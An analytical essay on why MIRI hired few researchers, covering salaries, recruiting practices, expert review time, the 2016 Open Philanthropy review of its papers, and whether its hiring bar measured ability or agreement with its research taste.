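MIRI had trouble recognizing talent even when a hire worked out. *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations* (Naik, 2014) discusses employers who have money but cannot hire. Commenting on the post in 2014, Muehlhauser pointed out that he had come to MIRI with no executive experience, and that Soares had no research publications and had learned logic and model theory only a few months before MIRI hired him. There were probably other good hires available, Muehlhauser wrote, "but I just don't know what they look like". Another commenter, gwern, had suggested that employers are short of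 people whose talent they can reliably diagnose, and Muehlhauser found this the most plausible kind of scarcity.

Daniel Kirmani, one of the critics in 2022, suggested a way to save reviewers' time: ask people to produce a lot of research, check a small random sample carefully and pay according to its quality. If reviewers read one piece in ten and pay ten times its value v, the author can expect

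(1/10) × 10v = v,

which is the same as if they had read everything and paid the normal price. This might motivate researchers, at least those who could afford to go unpaid when nobody read their work. It would be a bad way to find a breakthrough. If nearly all the value is in one piece, the reviewers have a 90% chance of never opening it.

Others proposed prizes. One commenter suggested paying $10 million for any research that Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano said had moved alignment forward. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had a little more hope, though not much, for separating credible promises to pay big money for good work once it is done from advance payments to people who might do good work later. With a prize, the funder doesn't have to predict who will succeed, but someone still has to judge the entries, and the entrants need income while they work.

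These objections defeat Yudkowsky's extreme version of the claim that good work takes a lot of effort to recognise, but a more moderate version still stands. The claim is strongest for untested people with vague ideas, and most of the people a wider search would have brought in fit that description.

### People who come for the money

Kokotajlo asked why, if a six-figure salary was enough to attract clever people, nobody who thought the whole subject was science fiction had come to MIRI with a useful extension of logical induction. He had never heard of such a case.

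Another commenter, David Piepgrass, replied by asking who was offering six figures and said he might have signed up if he had known. Melvin, a critic, hadn't heard of any well-paid research posts at MIRI either. The tax filings suggest that most of MIRI's mathematicians earned less than $100,000 until at least 2018. People can't respond to an offer they have never heard of, and MIRI may not have made one, so the lack of applicants is poor evidence about whether high pay would attract researchers.

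Yudkowsky described part of this problem in 2014. He wrote that an employer that neither advertises very high salaries nor is known for paying them may never hear from very strong people who are keen on money, and so may never have to decide whether to pay them that much.

Kokotajlo had met people who claimed to be concerned about AI risk but didn't really care, and he thought their work tended to be mediocre. A commenter on Naik's post had similarly worried that a salary of $300,000 might attract a worse pool of applicants than one of $200,000, because impostors would have more reason to apply.

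A former MIRI employee, one of three people loosely responsible for recruitment, said in the 2022 discussion that MIRI lacked strong managers and so wanted people who could work out for themselves what would reduce the danger from AI. Someone who had come for $1 million a year, the employee said, might instead try to make MIRI good at extracting money from its funders. The employee could imagine an organisation that made excellent use of "mercenaries" but said MIRI wasn't one.

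This is believable, and it makes the premise a claim about MIRI's management. Other employers do get good work from mathematicians they pay well. One commenter mentioned Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions and later left MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Huawei has also recruited four Fields Medal winners, according to the same commenter, who could not say how far money had influenced any of them. *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a more recent post, describes "droves of academics" considering jobs at leading AI companies, though its author thinks recruiting mathematicians to alignment is much harder.

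A higher salary can also allow people to take a job they want for other reasons. Soares had met people who cared about the work but assumed MIRI couldn't pay them enough to support a family. Higher pay would have helped them without changing their motives, so this premise fails as a general reason against raising salaries.

### The experts' time

The earlier formula for hiring left out the time of the people who assess and supervise recruits. Write E for the hours they can spare each year and t for the hours they spend per hire. Then

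hires = min(B / w, N, E / t),

rounded down, where B / w is the number of researchers the budget covers and N is the number of suitable people who would accept. The hours per hire include time spent on candidates who turn out to be unsuitable:

t = a / s + m,

where a is the time needed to assess one candidate, s is the share of assessed candidates who are suitable, and m is the time needed to supervise a new recruit.

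The experts in an imaginary group have 1,200 hours to spare. Each assessment takes 20 hours, and each recruit needs 200 hours of supervision.

| Imaginary case | Suitable candidates | Expert hours per hire | Hires the experts have time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 20 | 600 | 2 |
| A recruiter screens out half the candidates, all unsuitable | 1 in 10 | 400 | 3 |
| A high salary doubles the applicants, and all the extra ones are unsuitable | 1 in 40 | 1,000 | 1 |

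In the last case the higher salary makes hiring worse, even if it costs the group nothing. But money can still help when expert time is short, because it can pay for a competent recruiter, who would improve hiring.

The former employee's recollections support both points. Buck Shlegeris was MIRI's best recruiter but was also good at research, and MIRI used roughly one year of his time to gain about a year of equivalent work from others. On that estimate, which mostly concerns engineers, the recruiting drive barely made up for the time he put into it. But the employee also once found an exciting applicant in the "maybe" part of MIRI's inbox and successfully referred her to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Someone other than Yudkowsky could read the inbox, as long as they knew the field well.

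Kirmani doubted that talented people needed much supervision. He argued that gathering them and telling them to work on a problem had succeeded at Bell Labs and in the Manhattan Project, and that gathering them was the hard part. Another participant answered that the Manhattan Project had a concrete engineering problem that many people could work on. MIRI's staff were still trying to state many of their problems precisely, so Bell Labs is the fairer comparison, though someone there still had to choose the people.

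### The job page

The critics had a stronger argument about how MIRI advertised. The "recommended path" on MIRI's page for research fellows was to attend a research workshop, go to several meetings of the nearest MIRIx group and post interesting new results on MIRI's forum. According to the wording Melvin quoted, the workshop was compulsory.

The commenter Froolow said the page looked like a scam. Timeshare sellers often invite people to a workshop before making their pitch, but respectable employers rarely invite people to one before accepting an application. Froolow spent ten minutes looking for the next workshop and found only a list of old ones, the latest from 2018. It was also unclear who would pay for travel. Britain had two MIRIx groups, but people in many other countries would have had to fly to one. Froolow estimated that even Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of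 California, Los Angeles, was six hours' drive from the nearest group.

Several people objected to the unpaid research. One compared it to Microsoft asking an experienced programmer for a six-month unpaid internship with no promise of a job. A defender replied that universities demand years of study before considering anyone for a post. But a doctorate in computer science is useful to many employers, while a record of posts about MIRI's research problems was useful mainly to MIRI, so a candidate who failed had much less to show for the effort. The comparison with universities was becoming less unfair by 2022. Another participant listed four more alignment groups that were hiring and did not insist on such a record.

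The workshop requirement is the most damaging detail, because a newcomer who followed the instructions in 2022 had no workshop to attend. MIRI's workshops for programmers had stopped in 2020, and its list of research workshops ended in 2018. MIRI also said on its website that it was hiring less than in recent years. All this fits its later admission that it made no effort to expand the agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022. Kokotajlo may have been right that MIRI was desperate for useful research, but it was not recruiting as if it were desperate for staff.

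However, the page is a poor guide to earlier years, when MIRI was recruiting programmers much more actively. The critics mistook a neglected advertisement for MIRI's whole recruiting effort.

MIRI's public image had already put off some of the people it might have wanted to recruit. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* describes a machine learning researcher who thought Yudkowsky's old page for would-be AI programmers was clearly written by a crank, and who disliked everything associated with him. A higher salary might not have won that person over, but MIRI could have taken down or rewritten the page for almost nothing.

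### Salaries and headhunters

Melvin said MIRI was competing for people who could easily get jobs paying more than $500,000 a year at the largest technology companies. The former employee remembered a smaller gap, with MIRI paying engineers $100,000 to $200,000 from about 2018, perhaps 60% of what they could have earned somewhere like Facebook. That implies a market salary of roughly $170,000 to $330,000. Melvin's figure probably fits more senior people.

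Before then, MIRI asked new staff how much they needed for money not to be an issue. In 2016 the former employee gave two figures, and MIRI preferred the lower one, which would have left $1,000 a month after expenses. The other was three times as high and would have matched the employee's previous income as a data scientist in Texas, adjusted for the cost of living.

MIRI's leaders had given a revealing explanation for low pay in the 2014 discussion. Naik listed five reasons why an organisation with money might fail to hire talented people. Yudkowsky said that in his experience three of them mattered, in this order:

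1. Paying one person far more than everyone else causes trouble among the staff.
2. The people who control the money resist high salaries irrationally.
3. Suitable people really are scarce.

Muehlhauser agreed with the ranking, based on his time at MIRI. He admitted that he had repeatedly resisted higher salaries, and that the board had been right to overrule him in two cases. By then he was more worried about donors, some of whom might prefer charity workers to live like martyrs. So in March 2014 the two people best placed to know ranked the scarcity of researchers below two obstacles that concerned MIRI's own pay, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that money made no difference.

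Froolow proposed that MIRI hire a specialist firm to find candidates and then pay those candidates well. Such a search might cost $50,000 per hire, or $100,000 for an exceptionally careful one. Ten searches at the higher price would have cost $1 million, which MIRI could afford by 2022. As far as the critics knew, MIRI had never tried this.

Opponents said that recruiters would not know what to look for, because the qualities MIRI wanted do not appear on a LinkedIn profile. *Be careful with outsourcing hiring* makes the broader point that an employer who doesn't understand hiring can't judge the people it pays to do it. The former employee doubted that MIRI could have deliberately found a good recruiter, and thought it had been lucky to get the one it later hired. But a headhunter could have been useful without recognising research taste, since anyone could have compiled a list of recent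 doctoral graduates in logic and formal epistemology and asked whether they wanted to hear more.

In reply to the critics, the former employee admitted that MIRI had put only half-hearted effort into this kind of recruiting and that its slow responses may have lost it some candidates. The employee urged anyone with real experience of recruiting for such projects to contact MIRI, and offered to pester the staff until they gave that person an interview.

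### Funding any promising idea

The MIRI staff member who replied to the call for more second-rank researchers thought MIRI's existing policy was sufficient. MIRI already intended to find funding for anyone whose ideas had "a shred of hope", and the staff member asked what a larger hiring drive would add.

More money could have supported people before they had a promising idea. Under MIRI's policy, newcomers had to learn the subject and produce something at their own expense, then persuade MIRI that their work was promising. This saved MIRI from supervising people who might never make progress, but it favoured those who had savings or a job that left them time to think.

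The staff member also cited an argument by Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, against growing the field indiscriminately. It concerned what Flint called the flywheel model, in which research attracts money and recruits, who produce more research and so attract more of both. This cycle can speed up even if the research isn't getting closer to solving the problem, especially if newcomers choose questions on which they can easily publish. Yudkowsky made that complaint about the existing field in *AGI Ruin*.

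Growth could also do direct harm. One participant in the 2022 debate gave OpenAI as an example of a project that had hired people to work on alignment and, in Yudkowsky's view, made the danger worse. *What just happened?* similarly argues, at greater length, that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade. By contrast, *AI safety undervalues founders* criticises funders for holding back the growth of new organisations, sometimes on purpose.

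The flywheel argument is a good objection to hiring people merely to make the field larger, but a weaker objection to hiring five more logicians to work on MIRI's existing problems. Five logicians would probably not have sped up AI development much, and they were too few to swamp the field with bad papers.

### What people had tried

Participants on both sides often spoke as if somebody had already tested the obvious ideas. Most of the tests are hard to check.

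| Attempt | Reported result | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Paying university professors to work on problems that did not interest them | It "doesn't particularly work" | Yudkowsky's own statement, without names, numbers or dates |
| Paying leading academics to engage with MIRI | None given | Hearsay, from Kokotajlo's memory |
| Open Philanthropy recruiting in roughly the way the critics suggested | Failure | Hearsay, as Kokotajlo said someone had told him |
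| Offering leading researchers more than $500,000 a year | Frequent refusals, from a small number of people | An unsourced comment, mostly about machine learning and computer science |
| Training mathematics and computer science students for six months to two years | They needed too much help from existing researchers | Hearsay, as the commenter gave it as an understanding |
| Hiring someone to learn machine learning in depth on MIRI's pay | MIRI tried out more than one person and hired nobody | First-hand, from the former employee |

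The last case shows a difficulty with paying people to learn. MIRI would have been training its recruit for a much better-paid job elsewhere, so it had to assess both whether candidates could learn the skill and whether they would then leave. The former employee never found a way to do this. But the post was for a machine learning specialist, and a mathematician who learned MIRI's theory of logical uncertainty would have had fewer tempting offers.

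One commenter suggested paying Tao $500,000 to spend six months a year on alignment, leaving the other six for his own mathematics, and others wanted to offer him $10 million. Kokotajlo said people had made such proposals many times. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI would "absolutely pay him if he showed up", but that every adviser he had asked said money could not make someone like Tao work on a problem that didn't interest him.

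That advice was a prediction, and no one in the discussion reported making Tao an offer. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, said in a March 2022 podcast that he had told Tao that AI safety was more pressing than the mathematics he was working on. But Hassabis imagined assembling the world's best scientists later, when AI came closer to a dangerous level, so this was not a job offer either.

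In June 2022 a LessWrong user drafted an email to Tao and asked for comments before sending it. Readers found it pushy and warned that a series of clumsy messages from strangers might make him less willing to listen. The user dropped the plan after hearing that someone better placed would approach Tao soon. When another reader later asked what had happened, no one in the thread reported a result.

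Some participants looked for people who were easier to persuade. One proposed an open invitation to mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists to spend a sabbatical on alignment, since even very good academics in theoretical fields can be short of funding. Another pointed out that Scott Aaronson, a prominent theoretical computer scientist, had said he might consider spending a year on the subject. Soon afterwards Aaronson announced that he would do so at OpenAI. His case shows that an employer could recruit a theorist of his standing who was already interested by making a suitable offer, but not that money can create that interest.

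Prizes had barely been tried. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation, ran one for ideas about how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, with much more money than he had put into a similar effort in 2018.

### The offer MIRI never made

Two of Kokotajlo's premises hold in a limited form. Judging unproven researchers was expensive, and MIRI had few people who could do it. These are good reasons to expect that doubling salaries would have less than doubled the number of good researchers. The claim about uneven talent, if true, is a reason to spend more on the search. The claim about motives mostly describes MIRI's difficulty in managing people who did not share its concerns.

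The critics' experiment would have been fairly cheap compared with the sums under discussion. Hiring five mathematicians at $300,000 each, with a $100,000 search for each one, would have cost $2 million in the first year before overheads. That was more than MIRI spent in all of 2015, when Soares said most clearly that he was short of people. In 2021 MIRI could easily have afforded it but had stopped trying to expand the team. The best opportunity was probably around 2018, when MIRI had about $9 million in reserve and still wanted mathematicians. At that time, though, MIRI put most of its recruiting effort into engineers.

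## Whether the bar measured ability or agreement with MIRI's taste

Critics in *Have You Tried Hiring People?* blamed low pay and poor recruiting for MIRI's small team. Another criticism is that, among the people it did meet, MIRI chose those who already found its questions and methods compelling, then described their small number as a shortage of ability.

The claim that MIRI hired for agreement with its taste comes mostly from a MIRI researcher, who described the institute's hiring in a LessWrong discussion some time after 2018. He said that MIRI, especially from 2015 to 2017, had reliably hired people with a certain philosophical stance and mathematical taste, who tended to like MIRI's decision theories, Löb's theorem and Haskell. He said altruism and views about how soon advanced AI would arrive had mattered very little compared with "philosophical competence, and thus, by proxy, philosophical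 agreement".

The commenter hg00 replied that judging competence by agreement "doesn't seem great for group epistemics", meaning a group's ability to find out when it is wrong. The favoured topics might have little in common apart from being popular around MIRI, in which case an interest in them would mainly show that a candidate had picked up MIRI's opinions. hg00 thought MIRI's work was important but would be stronger with people who disagreed, and suggested fixed-term visiting scholars, who could speak freely because their jobs would not depend on agreeing.

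In the 2014 discussion of talent-constrained organisations, Muehlhauser, who worked at MIRI, wrote that it faced a "genuine absence of talented people", which he thought unusual among employers. He argued that the world trains programmers and financiers but does not train people for Friendly AI research.

hg00 came close to joining the halves by complaining of a "rarity narrative", in which MIRI's circle believed that it alone took certain ideas seriously. But hg00 did not apply this to the hiring figures, so the full claim has no clear author. It is a combination of several people's remarks.

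### Why the number of hires can't settle it

Suppose 200 people apply to a research group and 10 of them could do the work. If the group's assessor recognises 40 per cent of able candidates, he or she finds four. The assessor would also find four if only four applicants could do the work and he or she recognised them all.

If K is the number of able candidates and r is the share of them the assessor recognises, then

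number found = K × r.

The group knows only the number found, and many pairs of K and r would produce it.

| Candidates who could do the work | Share recognised | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| 40 | 10% | 4 | 36 |

The assessor described in the last row would sincerely report that able people were very rare, because the 36 able people they missed would look the same to them as the 160 who could not do the work.

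The later success of the four people hired doesn't show whether the bar measured ability or agreement with MIRI's taste, because they would be able researchers in either case. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, calls the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". He says it produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas became foundational in discussions of agency. If he is right, MIRI rarely hired mathematicians unsuited to the work, but it could still have turned away several who were well suited to it.

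A second assessor would help. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works here. If the first assessor finds n₁ able people, the second finds n₂, and m people are on both lists, then

K ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If each assessor finds four people and they are the same four, the estimate is 4. If only two are on both lists, it is 8, and if only one is, it is 16.

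But the method works only if the assessors make mistakes independently. Two people with identical taste would choose the same four candidates and overlook the same six, and the formula would give 4 when the true number was 10. MIRI had several researchers who could assess candidates, but it had selected them for similar taste, so their agreement about a candidate was weaker evidence of ability than it seemed. It needed a judge who knew the subject well and did not share its taste.

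### The 2016 review

The closest thing to an outside judgement of MIRI's taste came from a funder, Open Philanthropy. It found MIRI's research hard to evaluate, so in 2016 it organised an unusually thorough review before deciding on a grant. The review covered the work of people MIRI had hired, not people it had rejected, so it can show whether MIRI's taste led to good research but not how many good researchers MIRI turned away.

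MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy, four about logical uncertainty and one about self-reference. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to know whether one more researcher would contribute much. This makes the review a better test of the hiring bar than a review of Yudkowsky's best work would have been.

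Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential. No outside reviewer saw it, but MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda would make AI safer. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

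They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research they might fund. They were less sure of the second conclusion, and some advisers thought a version of the agenda could be very valuable if somebody pursued it well. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

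Most reviewers considered the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output they had reviewed to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and said a supervised student would do substantially better.

The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-reference in proof-checking software. Its outside reviewer called it technically impressive and thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it. Open Philanthropy had struggled to find anyone with the right background to review it. Opinions on another paper, by Kosoy, were very mixed.

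The comparison with a graduate student casts some doubt on the claim that suitable people were almost non-existent, because universities train many mathematicians and computer scientists who could match that output, at least in technical difficulty. But the comparison is between one student and only a sample of the team's work. Soares later said that MIRI had produced ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

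### What MIRI predicted

MIRI had told Open Philanthropy in advance that, whether or not the research had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed unless they had far more discussion with MIRI than they had time for. Soares had estimated an 8 per cent chance that outside reviewers would consider one of the papers, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", good on its own, and a 20 per cent chance for another, "Inductive Coherence".

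The prediction was right, but it fits both explanations of MIRI's small team. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer has an 85 per cent chance of being unimpressed if MIRI's work is good and a 95 per cent chance if it is poor. Someone who began with even odds and heard one unfavourable review should then give the work a probability of

0.85 / (0.85 + 0.95) ≈ 47%

of being good. The review has hardly changed their mind. One favourable review would have changed it much more, because 15 per cent of reviewers would be impressed by good work and only 5 per cent by poor work:

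0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 75%.

If MIRI's prediction was well founded, the bad reviews were weak evidence against MIRI, and a good review would have been fairly strong evidence in its favour. MIRI could reasonably discount the reviews of busy outsiders, but this left it with little outside evidence that its taste was good.

### The gap in background

Gregory Lewis, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the review had given MIRI as fair a hearing as it could hope for. He pointed out that Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI. If MIRI couldn't convince someone like Dewey after 100 hours, he wrote, it would struggle to form the partnerships it needed with other AI researchers. He thought blaming the reviewers' lack of understanding made MIRI seem more like "a mystical tradition than a research group".

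Lewis considered it sensible for the field to try different approaches to AI risk, and he did not object to MIRI's choice of problems. He was more worried that MIRI's output was unimpressive on its own terms. He also thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair, because the reviewers had seen only selected papers.

Lewis and Soares had this exchange in late 2016, in the discussion of *MIRI update and fundraising case*. Soares's comments also appear in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*. He agreed that "Asymptotic Convergence" and "Inductive Coherence" were technically unimpressive. The proof in the first had taken less than a week. But he thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard the results were to prove, when the hard part was working out what to prove.

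In Soares's account, Scott Garrabrant first noticed that AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent with unlimited computing power, fails when it reasons about itself, and that no simple patch would fix this. He guessed that the missing ability might be either respecting logical relations or learning from patterns, the two abilities MIRI wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Two papers each gave an algorithm for one of these abilities, but Garrabrant noticed that the obvious way to achieve either ruled out the other. Soares considered this one of the main insights behind logical induction. An outsider who read only one of the papers would have seen an easy theorem and might not have guessed why anyone wanted it.

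This is a good example of what MIRI meant by research taste. It also shows why taste is hard to test, since Soares gave this explanation after logical induction had succeeded. After a success, a researcher can usually describe earlier, unimpressive papers as steps toward it. The story about Garrabrant would be more convincing if the reviewers could have read it, with a prediction of what would follow, before the later result existed.

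Soares gave several reasons for the gap between MIRI and its reviewers. MIRI had thought about these problems for more than a decade, so its views rested on long chains of reasoning and on knowledge of which approaches had failed. It also deliberately chose topics that universities and companies were likely to consider unimportant or too difficult. Understanding some of the research took the equivalent of several university courses, but nobody had written a textbook.

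Soares was not surprised that Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt were unconvinced, because MIRI had rarely talked to them about its reasons. Dewey's doubts did surprise him, since Dewey had done alignment research at Oxford. Soares took much of the blame. When Dewey asked what specific failure an AI system would show if its designers did not understand logical uncertainty, Soares tried to answer directly, when he should have explained that MIRI did not choose problems that way. Halfway through the review, Dewey wrote down what he thought he had learned, and Soares discovered that they had misunderstood each other on many points.

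The choice of papers also resulted partly from a misunderstanding. If Soares had been trying to impress outsiders, he might have sent Critch's work on Löb's theorem and the "grain of truth" paper, on how agents can reason about one another. MIRI did submit the grain of truth paper, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet some of the other criteria.

Poor explanation probably accounts for part of the result. But if Soares could not convey his reasons to a sympathetic specialist in many hours of conversation, a candidate at a four-day workshop had little chance of understanding them without already thinking in a similar way. MIRI would then have recognised such candidates as promising most easily, even without meaning to favour them.

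### Dewey's essay

In 2017 Dewey published an essay giving his own view of highly reliable agent design, MIRI's name for the part of its agenda that aims to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. He stressed that his colleagues and MIRI disagreed with parts of the essay, and that some of it was very likely wrong.

He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory in most of the ways it described, that advanced AI would have huge effects, and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. He also accepted that basic research driven by a sense of confusion had an outstanding record in other sciences. But he doubted whether anyone would be able to use this particular research.

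He thought the research had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it matured and others did relatively little alignment work. Taking other approaches into account, he lowered this to about 10 per cent. The approach he found most promising was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano.

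Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design a real AI system or fix a fault in one. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker claim than MIRI's. He said a successful application to current systems would be most likely to change his mind.

Dewey's other reason, which bears directly on the hiring bar, was that he expected more AI researchers to have become strong advocates of the research if it were very promising. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and distance from universities could explain why they had not. He thought these factors did explain why few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a major advance in philosophy. He believed this mostly because a very small number of philosophers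 who had examined the theory seriously had told him so.

Dewey believed a whole profession could overlook good work by MIRI. He did not think this had happened in AI research, because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had looked closely and been persuaded. The reviewers in 2016 had generally described the papers accurately, and some had praised Fallenstein and Kumar's. He thought people who disliked MIRI's style or did not understand it would have written cruder and more dismissive reviews.

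This is a careful argument, but a reviewer could describe a theorem correctly without seeing why it was the right one to prove, which was Soares's complaint. Dewey's advisers were better placed than most to see this. According to Open Philanthropy, Christiano had thought about the relevant problems longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. That could mean that understanding the problem makes MIRI's approach look better, or that people who like such an approach spend longer on the problem.

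Soares replied that Dewey's summary of MIRI's case was decent, but that he would put less emphasis on unknown dangers. As an example of a small, early mistake with lasting effects, he cited the way the programming language C marks the end of text, which was still causing security faults decades later. MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any system reasoning about the physical world would have to deal with it, and because understanding such reasoning might help with many failures. These reasons explain why MIRI preferred its problems, but they don't show that someone who preferred other problems had worse judgement.

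### A favourable reviewer

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant, partly because an unnamed reviewer thought highly of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also rated the reviewer as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

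One expert was enthusiastic, but Open Philanthropy remained sceptical because of the balance of its advisers' opinions. It said the case had become much more robust for the smaller claim that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It would not usually have made such a grant to a laboratory because of one review, but MIRI's history and distinctive outlook also influenced it. It worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had made more grants in the area.

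Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the next assessment would be no more favourable than the last. Lewis conceded, and the money went to MIRI at Shulman's request.

The favourable review is the best outside evidence that MIRI's taste could lead to work that an expert with a conventional reputation admired. It should count for less than the earlier calculation suggests, because a funder who keeps asking people will eventually find an admirer. Suppose nine independent reviewers assess the same work, one is impressed and eight are not. With the invented figures above, the evidence in favour is

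(0.15 × 0.85⁸) / (0.05 × 0.95⁸) ≈ 1.2,

which takes someone from even odds to about 55 per cent. The real reviewers read different papers, and logical induction may simply have been better than the others, so this calculation is only a warning against quoting the praise alone.

### Taste as part of ability

MIRI later admitted requiring a very close match in research taste, which supports the critics' claim that its bar measured agreement. MIRI's defenders can accept this and still argue that testing taste was a way of measuring ability. Newcomers to an established field can learn which questions matter from textbooks and supervisors, they can say, but where nobody agrees on the methods, a researcher who proves excellent theorems about the wrong things may contribute nothing.

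Garrabrant's path to logical induction makes the defence plausible. A commenter also supported it, and thought that a strong interest in philosophical questions was a key part of getting them right, just as nobody wins a Fields Medal without a strong interest in mathematics. A mathematician who is bored by logical uncertainty probably won't solve it, however able they are. But interest in the subject is a weaker requirement than agreement with MIRI, since many of the people most interested in decision theory spend their careers disagreeing about it.

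The MIRI researcher who had described the hiring gave a franker defence. He said that assessors without enough objective evidence of competence end up using agreement instead, and he thought academic philosophy did the same. But assessors can't screen out mistakes they are making, only ones they understand, so a candidate who understands more than the assessor will often seem wrong. Occasionally the assessor learns from the disagreement and realises how good the candidate is, but the researcher observed that this can happen only about as often as the assessor changes their mind.

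He tried to avoid the problem by asking himself how much he learned from talking to someone. This favoured people whose ideas were close enough to his own for him to translate, but who understood at least one thing better than he did. It is a better measure than agreement, but it would still miss anyone whose thinking was too far from his, and he said he found conversations with such people very hard to learn from.

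He also thought that people choosing between existing theories should seek out disagreement, but that people trying to produce new ideas may get further with colleagues who share their starting points. Otherwise they can spend all their time arguing about the basics. This is a sensible reason for a team of three to six people to hire similar researchers, but it only concerns who would be useful at MIRI. A rejected mathematician might still have done excellent work elsewhere. If an institute hiring on these grounds finds few suitable people, it cannot conclude that few people are able.

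### How much agreement MIRI required

The critics may have exaggerated how uniform the team was. The MIRI researcher described the shared outlook as "taking seriously the idea that you are a computation", later changing "a computation" to "an algorithm". Someone with this outlook thinks, for example, that several copies of them could exist, and so may find it natural to ask what all the copies should do. The researcher thought that Yudkowsky, Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Critch all shared the outlook, but said they disagreed widely about how soon AI would arrive, how likely disaster was and what to do about it.

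MIRI hired Taylor in 2015, and by the following year she was leading its second agenda, on machine learning. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, Soares said this had come about naturally as new researchers brought their own perspectives on alignment. If the bar had measured only loyalty to the existing agenda, MIRI probably would not have hired someone who soon started another one. However, MIRI's main priorities stayed largely the same, and Taylor's agenda was still about problems MIRI considered important.

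The researcher also believed that the outlook was a real cluster of interests that people had before they encountered MIRI. He had once thought it a lucky coincidence that his mathematical and philosophical interests all came together at MIRI, but had come to think they had a common cause. He predicted that people who were interested in some of these ideas in 2000, before LessWrong existed, would also have been interested in many of the others.

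hg00 doubted it. If you asked five philosophically minded doctoral students in science or mathematics to review the literature on taking seriously the idea that you are a computation, hg00 did not expect them to converge on Haskell and mathematical logic. Computational neuroscience seemed a more obvious choice. Another reader was familiar with much of MIRI's mathematics and philosophy but still thought of people as collections of atoms.

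Nobody seems to have tried either experiment, though an approximate version would be easy. A recruiter could give mathematicians who had never heard of MIRI short descriptions of twenty problems, half of them MIRI's, and ask which they would like to work on. If interest in one of MIRI's problems strongly predicted interest in the others, the researcher would be right that the taste exists independently of MIRI and is not just a local fashion. This would not show that people with the taste do better research.

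### What would show one taste to be better than another

One way to test taste is to predict progress and see whether it happens. Soares said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of MIRI's main problems within five years. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* he reported that Garrabrant had promptly developed logical induction, which Soares counted as serious progress on two or perhaps three of them. This was a success by a standard MIRI had set beforehand. But MIRI had chosen the problems and Soares judged the progress, so someone who thought the problems were the wrong ones would have no reason to be impressed.

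A more demanding test is whether people with different tastes can use the results. MIRI did not expect to pass it soon. In 2018 Nate Soares wrote that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction or functional decision theory and weren't supposed to be. For the time being, he said, the evidence that MIRI was becoming less confused had to come mainly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations. He compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electricity and magnetism became widely usable only after James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations.

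Faraday's taste proved right before most people could follow it, but his notebooks recorded experiments that others could repeat, so his contemporaries could check many of his claims without sharing his intuitions. Others could also check MIRI's theorems, but the theorems did not establish that MIRI was asking the right questions. When MIRI made its research private by default, outsiders lost much of their chance to apply it to their own problems. Later work by people outside MIRI is better evidence of whether its taste was right than anything MIRI said about itself.

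Agreement among experts is a third possible standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare research proposals, as part of measuring how well AI models judge such proposals. Before discussion, the researchers agreed about 53 per cent of the time. After pairs discussed their disagreements, their high-confidence judgements matched those of a separate pair about 68 per cent of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

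If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each pick it with probability p and make independent mistakes, they will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 53 per cent then corresponds to picking the better proposal about 62 per cent of the time, and agreement of 68 per cent to picking it 80 per cent of the time. The conversion is rough because it ignores ties. On these assumptions, experienced researchers have some ability to judge proposals, but a single person's first impression is not much better than a coin toss.

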